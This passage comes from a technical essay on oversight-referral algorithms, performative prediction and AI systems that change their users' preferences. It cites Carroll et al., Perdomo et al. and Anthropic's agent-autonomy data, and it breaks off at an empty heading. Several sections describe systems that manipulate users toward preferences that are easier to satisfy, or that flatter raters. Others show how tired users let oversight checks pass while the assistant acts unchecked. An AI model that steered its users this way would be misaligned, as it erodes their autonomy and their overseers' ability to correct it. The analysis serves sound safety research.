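ε + (1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8·log(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4·log(4/δ)/(3μN)

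The second term is the familiar limit on the cut-off's movement. The last two come from the randomness of the referrals. The table below gives the sum of the terms after ε for μ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. Its second column assumes that the user objects to one case in twenty.

| Cases where help mattered (N) | All cases | Slack from the cut-off's movement | Slack from random referrals | Total |
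|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a 10% target, 10,000 objections therefore guarantee only that the assistant misses no more than 30%. A person who handles 100 cases a day would need more than five years to reach that many objections. A product with a cut-off shared by all its users could reach it in days. Kiyani and colleagues simplify the last line of the proof, which makes the theorem's bound slightly looser. Without the simplification, the slack at 10,000 objections is 0.13.

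### Why the bound holds while the score is learning

The proof uses the score only to tell which side of the cut-off a case falls on. If the cut-off drops below 0, SOS refers everything and the cut-off can only rise. If it exceeds 1, SOS makes only random referrals, and any objection found this way lowers the cut-off. The cut-off therefore stays between −η/μ and 1 + η/μ (−0.5 and 1.5 in the example), and the updates cancel as before.

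This controls the weighted count of misses, which SOS can calculate. The true count differs from the weighted count only because of the random draws that decide which low-scoring cases to refer. Each draw adds zero to the difference in expectation, given everything that happened before it. Freedman's inequality limits how far a sum of such terms can stray from zero, so it bounds the total difference.

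The weights θ can therefore be wrong, change suddenly or never settle, as long as SOS fixes the score before each draw. The two learners don't need to run at different speeds either.

The harder question is whether the proof allows cases to depend on what the assistant did earlier. A user who has just seen a bad purchase may object more the next day, and the tracking theorems for moving targets exclude this kind of influence. In their appendix, Kiyani and colleagues take all probabilities over the algorithm's own random draws and condition each draw on the full history and the current case. This part of the proof therefore holds in the coupled system, where the next case and the user's mood and even preferences can depend on earlier referrals.

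The proof applies Freedman's inequality as if the number of objections, N, were fixed, but if users react to the assistant, N depends on the random draws too. A standard repair, which seems to work here, is to apply the inequality separately to N between 1 and 2, between 2 and 4, and so on, and divide δ among these ranges. For up to a million objections, this takes 20 ranges and less than doubles the slack. The theorem as written is therefore slightly too strong for a user who reacts, but a similar bound should hold.

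### What the experiments tested

Kiyani and colleagues tested SOS on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans for a robot, and competition mathematics. The agents were three older models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and GPT-4o-mini. Help consisted of further test results, a database query, information about the house, or advice from a stronger AI model.

As a baseline, each model decided for itself when to ask. SOS then received that model's own miss rate as its target, so the comparison shows which method needs less help for the same number of misses. These are four of the twelve baselines:

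| Task and model | Help mattered | Model asked | Helpful cases missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemini | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |
| Tables, Qwen | 24.0% | 76.4% | 10.8% | 23.6% |
| Diagnosis, Gemini | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 16.8% | 28.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% |

The last column shows the share of cases in which the model did not ask. In three of the twelve pairings, including the two at the bottom of the table, the model's judgment about when to ask was no better than asking at random at the same rate.

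SOS's miss rate converged toward its target in all twelve pairings with every type of score. Scores learned from a numerical summary of the input reduced requests for help in all twelve pairings, and scores that started from the model's stated confidence and learned a correction reduced them in eleven. Stated confidence alone was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than the baseline.

These results support the theorem's claim that a poor score increases referrals rather than reducing accuracy. They are less informative about safety. The targets ranged from 10.8% to 71.4% because they were set to match the models' failure rates, and few users would accept an assistant that misses even a tenth of the actions they object to. The savings were also measured against weak baselines, and the researchers tuned the step sizes and exploration rate for each pairing. No people took part and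 no preferences changed, so only the proof supports the claim that SOS handles drift.

### What an average leaves out

A method can ignore the data and still have the correct average error rate. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, construct a method that always outputs either every possible answer or none, yet has exactly the right expected error rate. Similarly, an assistant that ignores its score and refers 90% of cases at random would meet a 10% miss rate.

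Misses can also cluster in time. *conformalForecast* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, states that a correct long-run average doesn't imply the right coverage at each moment or in every local window. But the cancellation proof also applies to any stretch of consecutive cases. If every case gets a label, the miss rate over any W objections is within (1 + 2η)/(ηW) of the target. With η = 0.05, that is 22 percentage points for 100 objections and 4.4 points for 500, and the assistant can miss at most about two dozen in a row. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the same formula would allow an error rate of 50% over 500 trading days. Their results were far better than that, for reasons the theorem doesn't explain.

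To bound the error at each moment, one has to bring drift back into the theory. Liang and colleagues do so for independent cases that all get labels. Their method restarts its calibration whenever the recent error count is further off than chance would explain. If D is the total movement of the score's distribution, the gaps between actual and target coverage add up to at most order

√T + D^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

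apart from logarithmic factors, and no method based on past scores can do better in the worst case. With a drift of 0.001 per case and constants of 1, the average gap after 10,000 cases is 0.11, and more data barely reduce it. Gibbs and Candès also have a bound for single steps, which likewise depends on drift and favors larger steps when drift is faster. CARE's guarantee at every step avoids this dependence only by assuming that preferences don't change.

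Misses can also concentrate on one kind of case. If a tenth of all objections are to purchases, the assistant could miss every one of those and still meet a 10% target. A separate cut-off for each kind of case would prevent this, but with ten equally common kinds, each cut-off would have a tenth of the evidence and about three times the slack.

With a poor score, SOS has to refer more cases to meet the guarantee. Suppose the user objects to 5% of cases, and the target and exploration rate are both 10%. SOS would refer about 14% of all cases with a perfect score, most of them at random, but 90% with a useless one. The score also affects stability. When Gibbs and Candès measured errors in stock volatility without adjusting for its expected level, coverage swung much more widely around 90%.

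Extra referrals may even make the assistant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a coding agent whose human reviewers tire with every request, and finds that safety peaks at a referral rate below 100%. The result comes from applying a model of fatigue to real risk scores, not from observing people, but it agrees with the drop in blocked commands among Anthropic's paid testers. The proof of SOS relies on referring everything as its safe fallback, but that setting is also the most likely to exhaust the user.

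If users tire, the guarantee won't reflect it, because their answers at the time determine whether help mattered. Suppose an attentive user would object to 20 of 100 cases, but a tired user objects to only 5 of them. The other 15 no longer count as misses or toward the total, so the measured miss rate can stay at 10% while the assistant does far more that the user would once have stopped. The same happens if the assistant has gradually changed what the user considers acceptable.

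Even without fatigue, the rate depends on what counts as help. In the household task, Kiyani and colleagues tried two definitions for Gemini. The model on its own missed 51% of the helpful cases when the plan made with help had to reach a fixed quality, and 34% when any improvement counted. SOS met its target under both definitions, but the theorem provides no basis for choosing between them.

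## Treating people as part of the system

The guarantees described so far don't limit how much the assistant changes its user's preferences. A fifth group of methods models the user's reaction mathematically, treating preferences as an output of the system as well as its target.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most AI systems that work with people will change what those people want, whether or not the designers intend it. Advertisers, therapists and teachers already do this, often on purpose. A model of the system should include this effect, because leaving it out doesn't remove it.

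### Performative stability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, each set of model weights produces its own distribution of data. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. Retraining on those data returns the same weights, so an engineer who looks only at the data has no reason to change the weights.

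Three numbers determine whether retraining is sure to reach such a model. The sensitivity ε measures how strongly people respond. If the weights move by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best value. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on unlimited data converges to a single stable model if

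ε < γ/β

A change of 1 in the weights moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, that moves the best weights by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so each round brings the weights closer to the stable model. With a ratio of 0.8, each round may close only 20% of the remaining distance, and closing 99% of the original distance can take 21 rounds. If people don't react to the model, ε is 0 and one round is enough.

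*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that when people react too strongly to a model, once ε reaches γ/β, gradient descent can fail to converge with any sequence of step sizes. In the paper's experiments, releasing a new model after every label generally worked better when people reacted weakly, and releasing one after a batch of labels worked better when they reacted strongly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining loses its guarantee if any one of the three assumptions fails.

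The inbox assistant violates two of them. The loss behind its logistic score is almost flat where the score is very confident, so it has no minimum curvature unless the engineer adds a penalty on large weights. The cut-off also makes the user's reaction change abruptly, because a tiny change in a score can determine whether the assistant asks.

Suppose a user eventually reviews every payment, and approves a certain kind if the assistant asked first but objects if it didn't. If the score is above the cut-off, the assistant asks, the user approves, and retraining lowers the score to 0. The assistant then pays without asking, the user objects, and retraining raises the score to 1, so no score is stable. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, and real cut-offs can cause similar jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo,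 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where the graduation rate jumps at the predicted risk level that decides which students get extra help.

### Stability without limits on how people react

Farina and Perdomo avoid these problems by using a mixture of models. Their result applies to any learner with low regret compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight. If an engineer saves all T versions of the model and picks one at random for each case, the mixture is performatively stable up to an average error of regret/T. This holds no matter how strongly or abruptly people react.

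The proof compares each version with a fixed alternative on the data that version produced. The learner saw only one case from each version, so the observed advantage differs from the expected one by chance. These differences average zero, as in the proof for SOS. The rest is the regret, which is small by assumption. In the payment example, retraining on all past cases instead of only the latest makes the score hover around the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, the assistant asks about 80% of these payments.

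Farina and Perdomo also extend the proof to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as when a user slowly comes to trust an assistant. They also extend it to several systems that influence the same people, without the earlier requirement that the square root of the sum of the squared ratios εβ/γ be below 1. Even four systems with a ratio of 0.5 each failed that requirement.

The score learner fits this theorem fairly well if its steps shrink at a suitable rate and its weights stay bounded. But cases the assistant doesn't refer add no loss, so the guarantee covers only the referred ones. The guarantee is also relative to fixed weights, which themselves do badly if the user's views drift for outside reasons.

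### Tracking a moving equilibrium

Cutler and colleagues let the data depend on both the time and the deployed weights, so the stable point moves. The learner's corrections should reflect how people would react to a system already at that point, but its data show only how they react to the current weights, which biases every correction. The bias is at most proportional to the distance from the stable point, so if people react weakly enough, it weakens the pull toward that point without reversing it. Cutler and colleagues prove that their tracking bounds still hold, "with essentially no loss in efficiency".

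That describes the form of the bounds. The numbers in them can get much worse, as the scalar model shows. Let x be the system's output, and suppose that

preference(t) = own view(t) + ε · x(t)

Here the curvature and smoothness are both 1, so the condition for stability is ε < 1. The system tracks the preference with a constant step η. Substituting the preference into the usual update gives

x(t+1) = x(t) + η(1 − ε) · (own view(t)/(1 − ε) − x(t)) + η · noise(t)

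The effective step is η(1 − ε), because the preference moves away as the output approaches it. The output and the preference are equal when both are the user's own view divided by (1 − ε), and this equilibrium drifts 1/(1 − ε) times as fast as the user's own view. If that view drifts by v per step, the output trails the equilibrium by v/(η(1 − ε)²). Tests of the system, however, measure the gap between the output and the current preference, which is only v/(η(1 − ε)).

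With η = 0.016 and v = 0.001, and leaving out noise:

| Influence ε | Effective step | Visible gap to the current preference | Distance to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.0032 | 0.31 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.0016 | 0.63 | 6.25 |

At ε = 0.8, the distance to equilibrium is 25 times as large as without influence, but the visible gap is only five times as large. With the best step size for this case, 0.08, the typical visible gap, now including noise, is 0.11, the same as for a user whom the system doesn't influence. The typical distance to equilibrium, however, is 0.55.

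When the preference reacts more slowly, the visible gap hides even more of the distance to equilibrium. Suppose the preference closes only 0.1% of its own gap per step. With ε = 0.8 and η = 0.016, the visible gap still settles at 0.31, but the distance to equilibrium eventually reaches about 27. If the user's own view stopped changing at that point, the user and the system would keep moving in the same direction by about 27 units, and any test along the way would show them in close agreement.

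Some of this depends on the formula. If the preference is a weighted average, with 20% from the user's own view and 80% from the output, the equilibrium is the user's own view. If the preference reacts immediately to the output, the output is five times as far from equilibrium as it would be without influence, but the gap a test can measure between output and preference is no larger. In both versions of the formula, that gap is a fifth of the remaining distance to equilibrium.

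When ε is above 1, the output keeps moving away from the resting point. With ε = 1.1 and η = 0.016, the distance grows about fivefold every 1,000 steps. Real outputs have limits, though. If the user's own view is 1 and the output can't exceed 10, the output rises to 10 and the preference to 12. No permitted output would be closer to 12, so this outcome is performatively stable. Farina and Perdomo present their theorem as an explanation of why common learning methods don't cause runaway feedback, but the theorem is also consistent with a system that pushes people's preferences as far as its output limit allows.

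Influence in the opposite direction makes tracking easier. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of travel forecasts, where predicting a quick trip attracts more drivers and slows the traffic. With ε = −0.8, the effective step is 1.8 times η, and the distance to equilibrium is about a third of what it would be without influence. The inbox assistant might benefit this way if users became more watchful when it asked less often.

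### A recommender whose users follow it

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyze a full pair of coupled learners. A list of numbers w describes each item, a list ψ describes what the user likes, and θ is the recommender's estimate of ψ. The recommender shows item k with a probability proportional to exp(a · w_k·θ), where a is the exploitation parameter. If a is 0, it picks items at random, and if a is very large, it almost always shows the one it considers best. The user's rating is w·ψ plus noise. The recommender then refits θ to all past ratings, as if ψ had never changed, while the user moves toward the item shown:

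ψ(t+1) = ψ(t) + β(t) · (w_shown − ψ(t))

Here β(t) is the user's step size. It shrinks like 1/t, on the grounds that early experiences shape people's preferences most. The ODE method turns the system into three smooth equations:

dθ/dτ = A · (ψ − θ)

dq/dτ = π(θ) − q

dψ/dτ = ρ · (average item shown − ψ)

In these equations, π(θ) lists the probability that the recommender shows each item, and q lists each item's share of past recommendations. The matrix A depends on both. The number ρ is the user's long-run speed relative to the recommender's.

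When all three rates are zero, θ equals ψ. The recommender has then learned the user's preferences correctly, even though it wrongly assumed they were fixed. But ψ also equals the average item shown, so the user has come to like what the recommender shows. Changing ρ alters the path but not the set of possible resting points.

The effect of exploitation is easiest to see with two items, at +1 and −1. The average item shown is tanh(aθ), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and the resting points solve ψ = tanh(aψ). If a is at most 1, the only solution is 0, and the user sees an even mix. If a is 2, there are also solutions at about 0.96 and −0.96, where the recommender shows the user's favorite 98% of the time. Near 0, the average item shown is about a times the estimate, so a has the same role as ε in the scalar example. The runaway starts at 1 in both cases.

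Lankireddy and colleagues state that all resting points are locally stable, but their calculation leaves out the effect of the estimate on what the recommender shows. With that effect included, the middle point is unstable whenever a is above 1. Heavy exploitation therefore polarizes users more than the theorem implies, since even a user who starts with no preference ends up with a strong one.

In a simulation with three items, users with different initial preferences all ended up at the same point when *a* was 7. When *a* was 8, they ended up at different points that depended on where they started. A designer who raised *a* slightly to get better ratings would have no warning that the long-run outcome would change.

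Many users can also share one model, with each user represented by a list of attributes. The recommender is sure to learn everyone's preferences if the lists have as many entries as there are users and no list is a combination of the others. Lankireddy and colleagues suggest adding a constant entry to every list, which makes a correct estimate possible with any number of users. However, the resting point that guarantees this is one where all users have the same preferences. In a simulation with 100 users and random attributes, about 70 users came to prefer the same item, and adding the constant entry raised that to all 100.

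Users who visit rarely are especially exposed. In another simulation, two users had almost identical attributes. When one made only 2% of all visits, that user received the other's recommendations and ended up with the other's preferences. When each made 49% of the visits, the recommender learned to distinguish them.

No real users took part, and the model makes recommendations too influential because its users have no views of their own to return to. If only 30% of the influence on a user came from the items shown and the rest came from a neutral view of their own, *a* would have to exceed about 3.3 before the user polarized in the two-item example.

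### Better scores from changing the person

A system with a good tracking score may have followed its user well or moved the user toward its own output. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for models that influence people in this way. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that results from deploying it, while a performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that results from its own deployment.

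Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The chance of heads is 60% plus 0.3 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 64%, which matches the chance of heads it produces. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest expected squared error, is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. Its error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable forecast, because it makes the coin more predictable. An engineer who minimizes the error after people have reacted therefore rewards the system for making people more predictable.

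Stability doesn't reward this, but it doesn't guarantee a good result either. If people react weakly and the loss is well behaved, the stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems that don't meet these conditions, in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model.

Carroll and colleagues generalize the objection. In their model, each action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how the person judges actions. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each given at the time, converting him produces a net gain from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class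 of problems, that a system with a long enough planning horizon will always change the person if the changed person can be satisfied better in the long run.

Shortening the system's planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation and removes the incentive for changes like Bob's conversion, whose rewards come later. But it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets the most engagement on the next click but then erodes trust. Avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

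The score learner and the threshold bandit don't plan ahead, so any change they cause in the user is a side effect, as with the recommender of Lankireddy and colleagues. An assistant trained to maximize approvals over several months would have an incentive to change the user.

### Whose preferences should count?

If preferences change, an engineer has to decide which of them the system should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful.

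| Standard | What it judges actions by | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Preferences at the start | Locks people into old views and can make them unhappy later |
| Current | Preferences at each moment | Rewards moving people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it permits the most influence |
| Natural | Preferences people would have had without the system | Rules out helping people improve on their natural path, and can still lead to influence |
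| Current, with influence banned | Preferences at each moment, which must develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Next step only | The person's reaction to the next action | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Endorsed | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can change the person anyway |
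| Unanimous | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The initial standard can still give a system an incentive to influence people, even though their later preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into it, and he then rates every step at −10. The same thing happens if someone picks the ambition as the endorsed preference. Regular updates don't necessarily prevent lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, it keeps him believing them, and he confirms those preferences at each update.

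Carroll and colleagues compare the final standard to the usual way of training language models, in which people rate an answer after reading it. By then, the answer may already have changed their judgment, for example through flattery.

For the inbox assistant, the choice of standard affects many ordinary cases. Suppose the user's tolerance has risen by 1 since the first week, and the cut-off is 0.20. Under the current standard, the assistant acts alone on cases to which the user would originally have objected up to 40% of the time. Under the initial standard, it asks about cases to which the user now objects as little as 8% of the time. Those questions waste time if the assistant earned the extra trust by doing good work, but they may be the only remaining protection if the user just got used to the assistant, and the feedback is the same in both cases.

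Carroll and colleagues propose the unanimous standard. A policy qualifies if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as having no system at all. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The standard permits influence that every version welcomes, which matters for tutors and therapy chatbots because their purpose is to change people. But in Bob's case, only inaction qualifies.

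In a simple version, the assistant would ask whenever any past or present version of the user would have wanted to be asked. Each period when the user was strict would then permanently add to the list of things the assistant asks about, even if the user later relaxed. After a few years, the assistant might ask about almost everything, and a tired user would approve it all. As a compromise, the assistant could follow current preferences for low-stakes, reversible actions, such as declining an invitation, and require old and current preferences to agree for payments. A person would still have to decide which actions belong in which group.

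Carroll and colleagues assume the system knows all the preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone wouldn't settle which standard to use. They doubt that a single correct standard exists, but note that people help each other acceptably without one.

Some of the standards also require an estimate of what the person would have wanted without the system. In the scalar example, an engineer who knew ε could subtract ε · x from each reading to track the user's own view. To estimate ε, the engineer could raise the output by 0.5 for a random half of the cases, lower it by 0.5 for the rest, and compare the feedback. If users reacted immediately, about 400 labels would give ε to within 0.2. If they closed only 0.1% of the gap per case, switching the output from case to case would have almost no measurable effect, so the engineer would have to hold each setting for thousands of cases.

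## Do people change more slowly than the system learns?

Tracking and timescale separation both depend on how fast people change compared with the system. A tracker needs steps large enough to keep up with its target, and timescale separation requires that the loops designed to be faster stay faster. If people learn how the system reacts to them, making it faster or slower can change where both end up, as well as how accurate the system is.

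### The slower side leads

People often adapt to a predictive model to get a better result from it, as when loan applicants open credit cards to raise their credit scores. Most earlier research on this behavior assumed that the institution using the model acts first and people respond immediately. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both sides learn gradually and study what happens when one learns much faster than the other.

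If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the company should choose a filter that will still work after they adapt. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, beating the current filter helps them little, because their results depend on how the filter is retrained after the change. Over time, they can learn which emails lead to the retrained filter that suits them best.

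In game theory, the leader is the side that chooses first, allowing for the other's response, and the outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The side that updates more slowly becomes the leader because the faster side settles on a response between the slower side's moves. Zrnic and colleagues prove this both for slower institutions and for slower people, assuming that people do about as well over time as they would have with the best fixed behavior. If the institution updates slowly, its average loss approaches what it would be as leader. If it updates quickly, both sides' losses approach what they would be if people led. An institution can therefore choose who leads if it can control how often it updates.

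Ride-sharing drivers have used this order to their advantage. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of drivers who went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back online.

Following can also benefit the institution. In one of the paper's examples, a linear model predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise the prediction. If the model leads, people shift by the full 2 units, which raises both their predictions and the model's loss by 0.40. If people lead, they shift by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the model rely less on the features. Their predictions then rise by 0.50, and the model's loss rises by 0.25. These figures assume a true effect of size 1 and a model without a constant term, since a constant term could cancel a shift that everyone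 makes. In a logistic model where only people with a negative label shift their features, both sides again do at least as well when people lead.

A difference in speed alone doesn't change the equilibrium. Two linear loops that respond only to each other's current values have the same resting point whatever their relative speeds. The outcome changes here because the slower side judges each choice by its result after the faster side has reacted. A user who judges each case on its merits isn't doing this, so they don't lead, however fast the assistant learns.

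The inbox user may have a reason to look further ahead. With c = 0.2, an objection lowers the cut-off four times as much as an approval raises it. A user who notices that objections lead to more questions might approve a slightly annoying action to avoid them, and the label would then partly measure the user's dislike of questions. The user can influence the assistant this way because it learns from one person. If thousands of users share a model, one user's answers barely change it, and only a coordinated group, like the drivers, can lead. Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as one player, so their theorems don't cover this difference.

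### Experiments with people and adaptive machines

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether the machine's speed changes what people do. Each of 20 online participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar as small as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position h, between −1 and 1, and on a number m that the machine controlled and the participant couldn't see. The machine had its own objective, for which the best response was m = h, and 60 times a second it closed a fraction α of the gap between m and h. Participants played 14 rounds of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of α: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

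If each side only responds to the other's current choice, both numbers end up at −0.2. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. If the person leads, both numbers are 0.2 and the person's loss falls from 0.144 to 0.080, while the machine's loss stays the same.

As the rate rose, participants moved from −0.2 to 0.2. Their average position at rate 0 was statistically indistinguishable from −0.2 and clearly different from 0.2, and at rate 1 the reverse was true. The result at rate 0 follows almost directly from the design, because the researchers fixed the machine at −0.2, where the participant's best reply is also −0.2. At rate 1, the machine copied the cursor immediately, so the participant only had to find the position with the smallest bar. Participants could produce both results without understanding that a machine was reacting.

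The rates in between are more informative about speed. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was a follow-up with five rates and 25-second rounds. In the main version, 30 participants moved a cursor in two dimensions to keep a circle small, and the machine also controlled two numbers. The Nash position was −0.25 in each dimension, and the position for a person who leads was 0.25. The times in the table assume 60 machine updates per second, as in the earlier study.

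| Machine's rate | Time to close 63% of its gap | Typical position of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never moves | Near −0.25 |
| 0.001 | 17 seconds | Near −0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 seconds | Near 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 seconds | Near 0.25 |
| 1 | Immediate | Near 0.25 |

The halfway point is at about 2 seconds, probably close to the time a person needs to try a new position and see the result. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift with a simulated person who tries a slightly different position, lets the machine react, and then moves in whichever direction made the bar smaller. A simulated person who calculated the best direction assuming the machine would stay still would reach the Nash equilibrium at any speed.

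The information people see also matters. Isa and colleagues gave another 30 participants a map of the costs at nearby positions, calculated as if the machine would not react. Their choices shifted toward the Nash equilibrium, as expected if they followed the map. But this version recorded 24 samples a second instead of 60. If the machine updated once per sample, it was also 2.5 times slower in real time, which could explain part of the shift.

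A machine can lead as well. In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine set m = L·h immediately within each round but changed L only between rounds. It compared pairs of 20-second rounds with slightly different values of L, then moved L in the direction that lowered its cost. After ten pairs, participants had moved from about 0.2 to near 0, the machine's optimum, where the participants' cost was 0.096 instead of 0.080. They still chose close to their best available position at each value of L. A company that tests two versions of an assistant for a month and keeps the one with the better business results uses much the same method, even if the assistant's learning algorithm never plans ahead.

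In all these experiments, the bar or circle defined what people wanted, so only their behavior could change. Estimating how fast their preferences change requires data from much longer use.

### How users of a coding agent change over months

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% at 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026, so this change took at most 152 days. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so the 40% figure describes very heavy users.

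The same users also interrupt the agent more often. Those with around 10 sessions interrupt 5% of its turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but part of the increase may be mechanical, because a user who has switched off approval prompts can only stop an action by interrupting. The increase is a problem for the running example, which describes the user with a single tolerance u, because u has risen if measured by auto-approval and fallen if measured by interruptions.

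Several things other than preferences could have produced these changes:

- **The users.** Some of the change may again reflect who stays and who quits. The user base also doubled between January and mid-February 2026.
- **The settings.** Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning and taken a while to switch it on.
- **The agent.** Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users with unchanged standards step in less often when the agent makes fewer mistakes.
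- **The tasks.** Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%.

A change in the tasks people give an agent can look like a change in their tolerance. In traffic from Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If 14% of all work moved from the simplest tasks to complex ones, human involvement would fall by almost 3 percentage points without anyone becoming more tolerant. We can't tell the two changes apart from the 400,000 sessions because they come from about 235,000 people, which is fewer than two sessions per person on average.

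Anthropic's finding that a growing share of users have standing permissions has a similar weakness. A permission stays in force until the user deletes it, so the share can keep rising even if nobody's attitude changes after the first week. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. A user who no longer sees prompts after that date may just have kept the default.

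### From measured change to drift per update

Converting the percentages to log-odds, the numbers that σ turns into probabilities, puts these changes on the scale of tolerance u. A rise from 20% to 40% is a change of 0.98, or 0.0065 a day over 152 days, and the daily rate is higher if users took less time. This assumes the whole change was in tolerance, which almost certainly overstates how much preferences moved. The table shows the conversion for all three measurements.

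| Measured change | Time | Drift between daily updates | Drift between monthly updates | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automatic approval, from 20% to 40% of sessions | At most 152 days | 0.0065 | 0.19 | More tolerant |
| Interruptions, from 5% to 9% of turns | At most 152 days | 0.0041 | 0.12 | Stricter |
| Standing permissions, up 5 points from about 50% of users | 35 days | 0.0057 | 0.17 | More tolerant |

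With daily retraining, the first change is negligible between versions. If people object to a case 20% of the time, they object to it 19.9% of the time a day later. With monthly retraining, the rate falls to 17% before the next version. The monthly drift of 0.19 is larger than the best tracker's typical error of 0.11 in the scalar model, so staleness would be a major source of error in an otherwise accurate system.

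For an assistant that learns from one person, drift per label matters more than drift per day. The rise in automatic approval took about 700 sessions, a drift of 0.0014 per session. If each session produced one label, this would be close to the drift of 0.001 that the scalar model assumes, and the best constant step would be 0.02, with a typical error of 0.12. But a typical Claude Code session has about four user prompts, each followed by around ten actions. If every action produced a label, the drift would be 0.000035 per label, the best step would be 0.0017, and the error would fall to 0.04. The same user can therefore change quickly or slowly relative to the system's learning, depending on how often the system collects labels.

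The averages also don't show how individuals change. Automatic approval would rise from 20% to 40% if every user became slightly more willing to use it, or if one user in five switched from never using it to always using it. In the second case, most users don't change at all and the rest switch in a single day. Small learning steps suit the users who don't change but are far too slow for those who switch.

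Attention changes much faster than any of these habits. Among Anthropic's paid testers, blocked commands fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop of 1.36 in log-odds, or up to about 0.027 per prompt. Although this compares different people, the drop per prompt is around 20 times the change in automatic approval per session.

Whether people or the system change faster depends on which human change is considered. A system that retrains daily changes much faster than users' habits but much more slowly than their attention, which declines within a session. Its training data therefore mix answers from fresh and tired users. An assistant that updates after every answer with a step of 0.016 could follow a user's fatigue during a long session, and learning faster would make this worse.

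### The missing measurements

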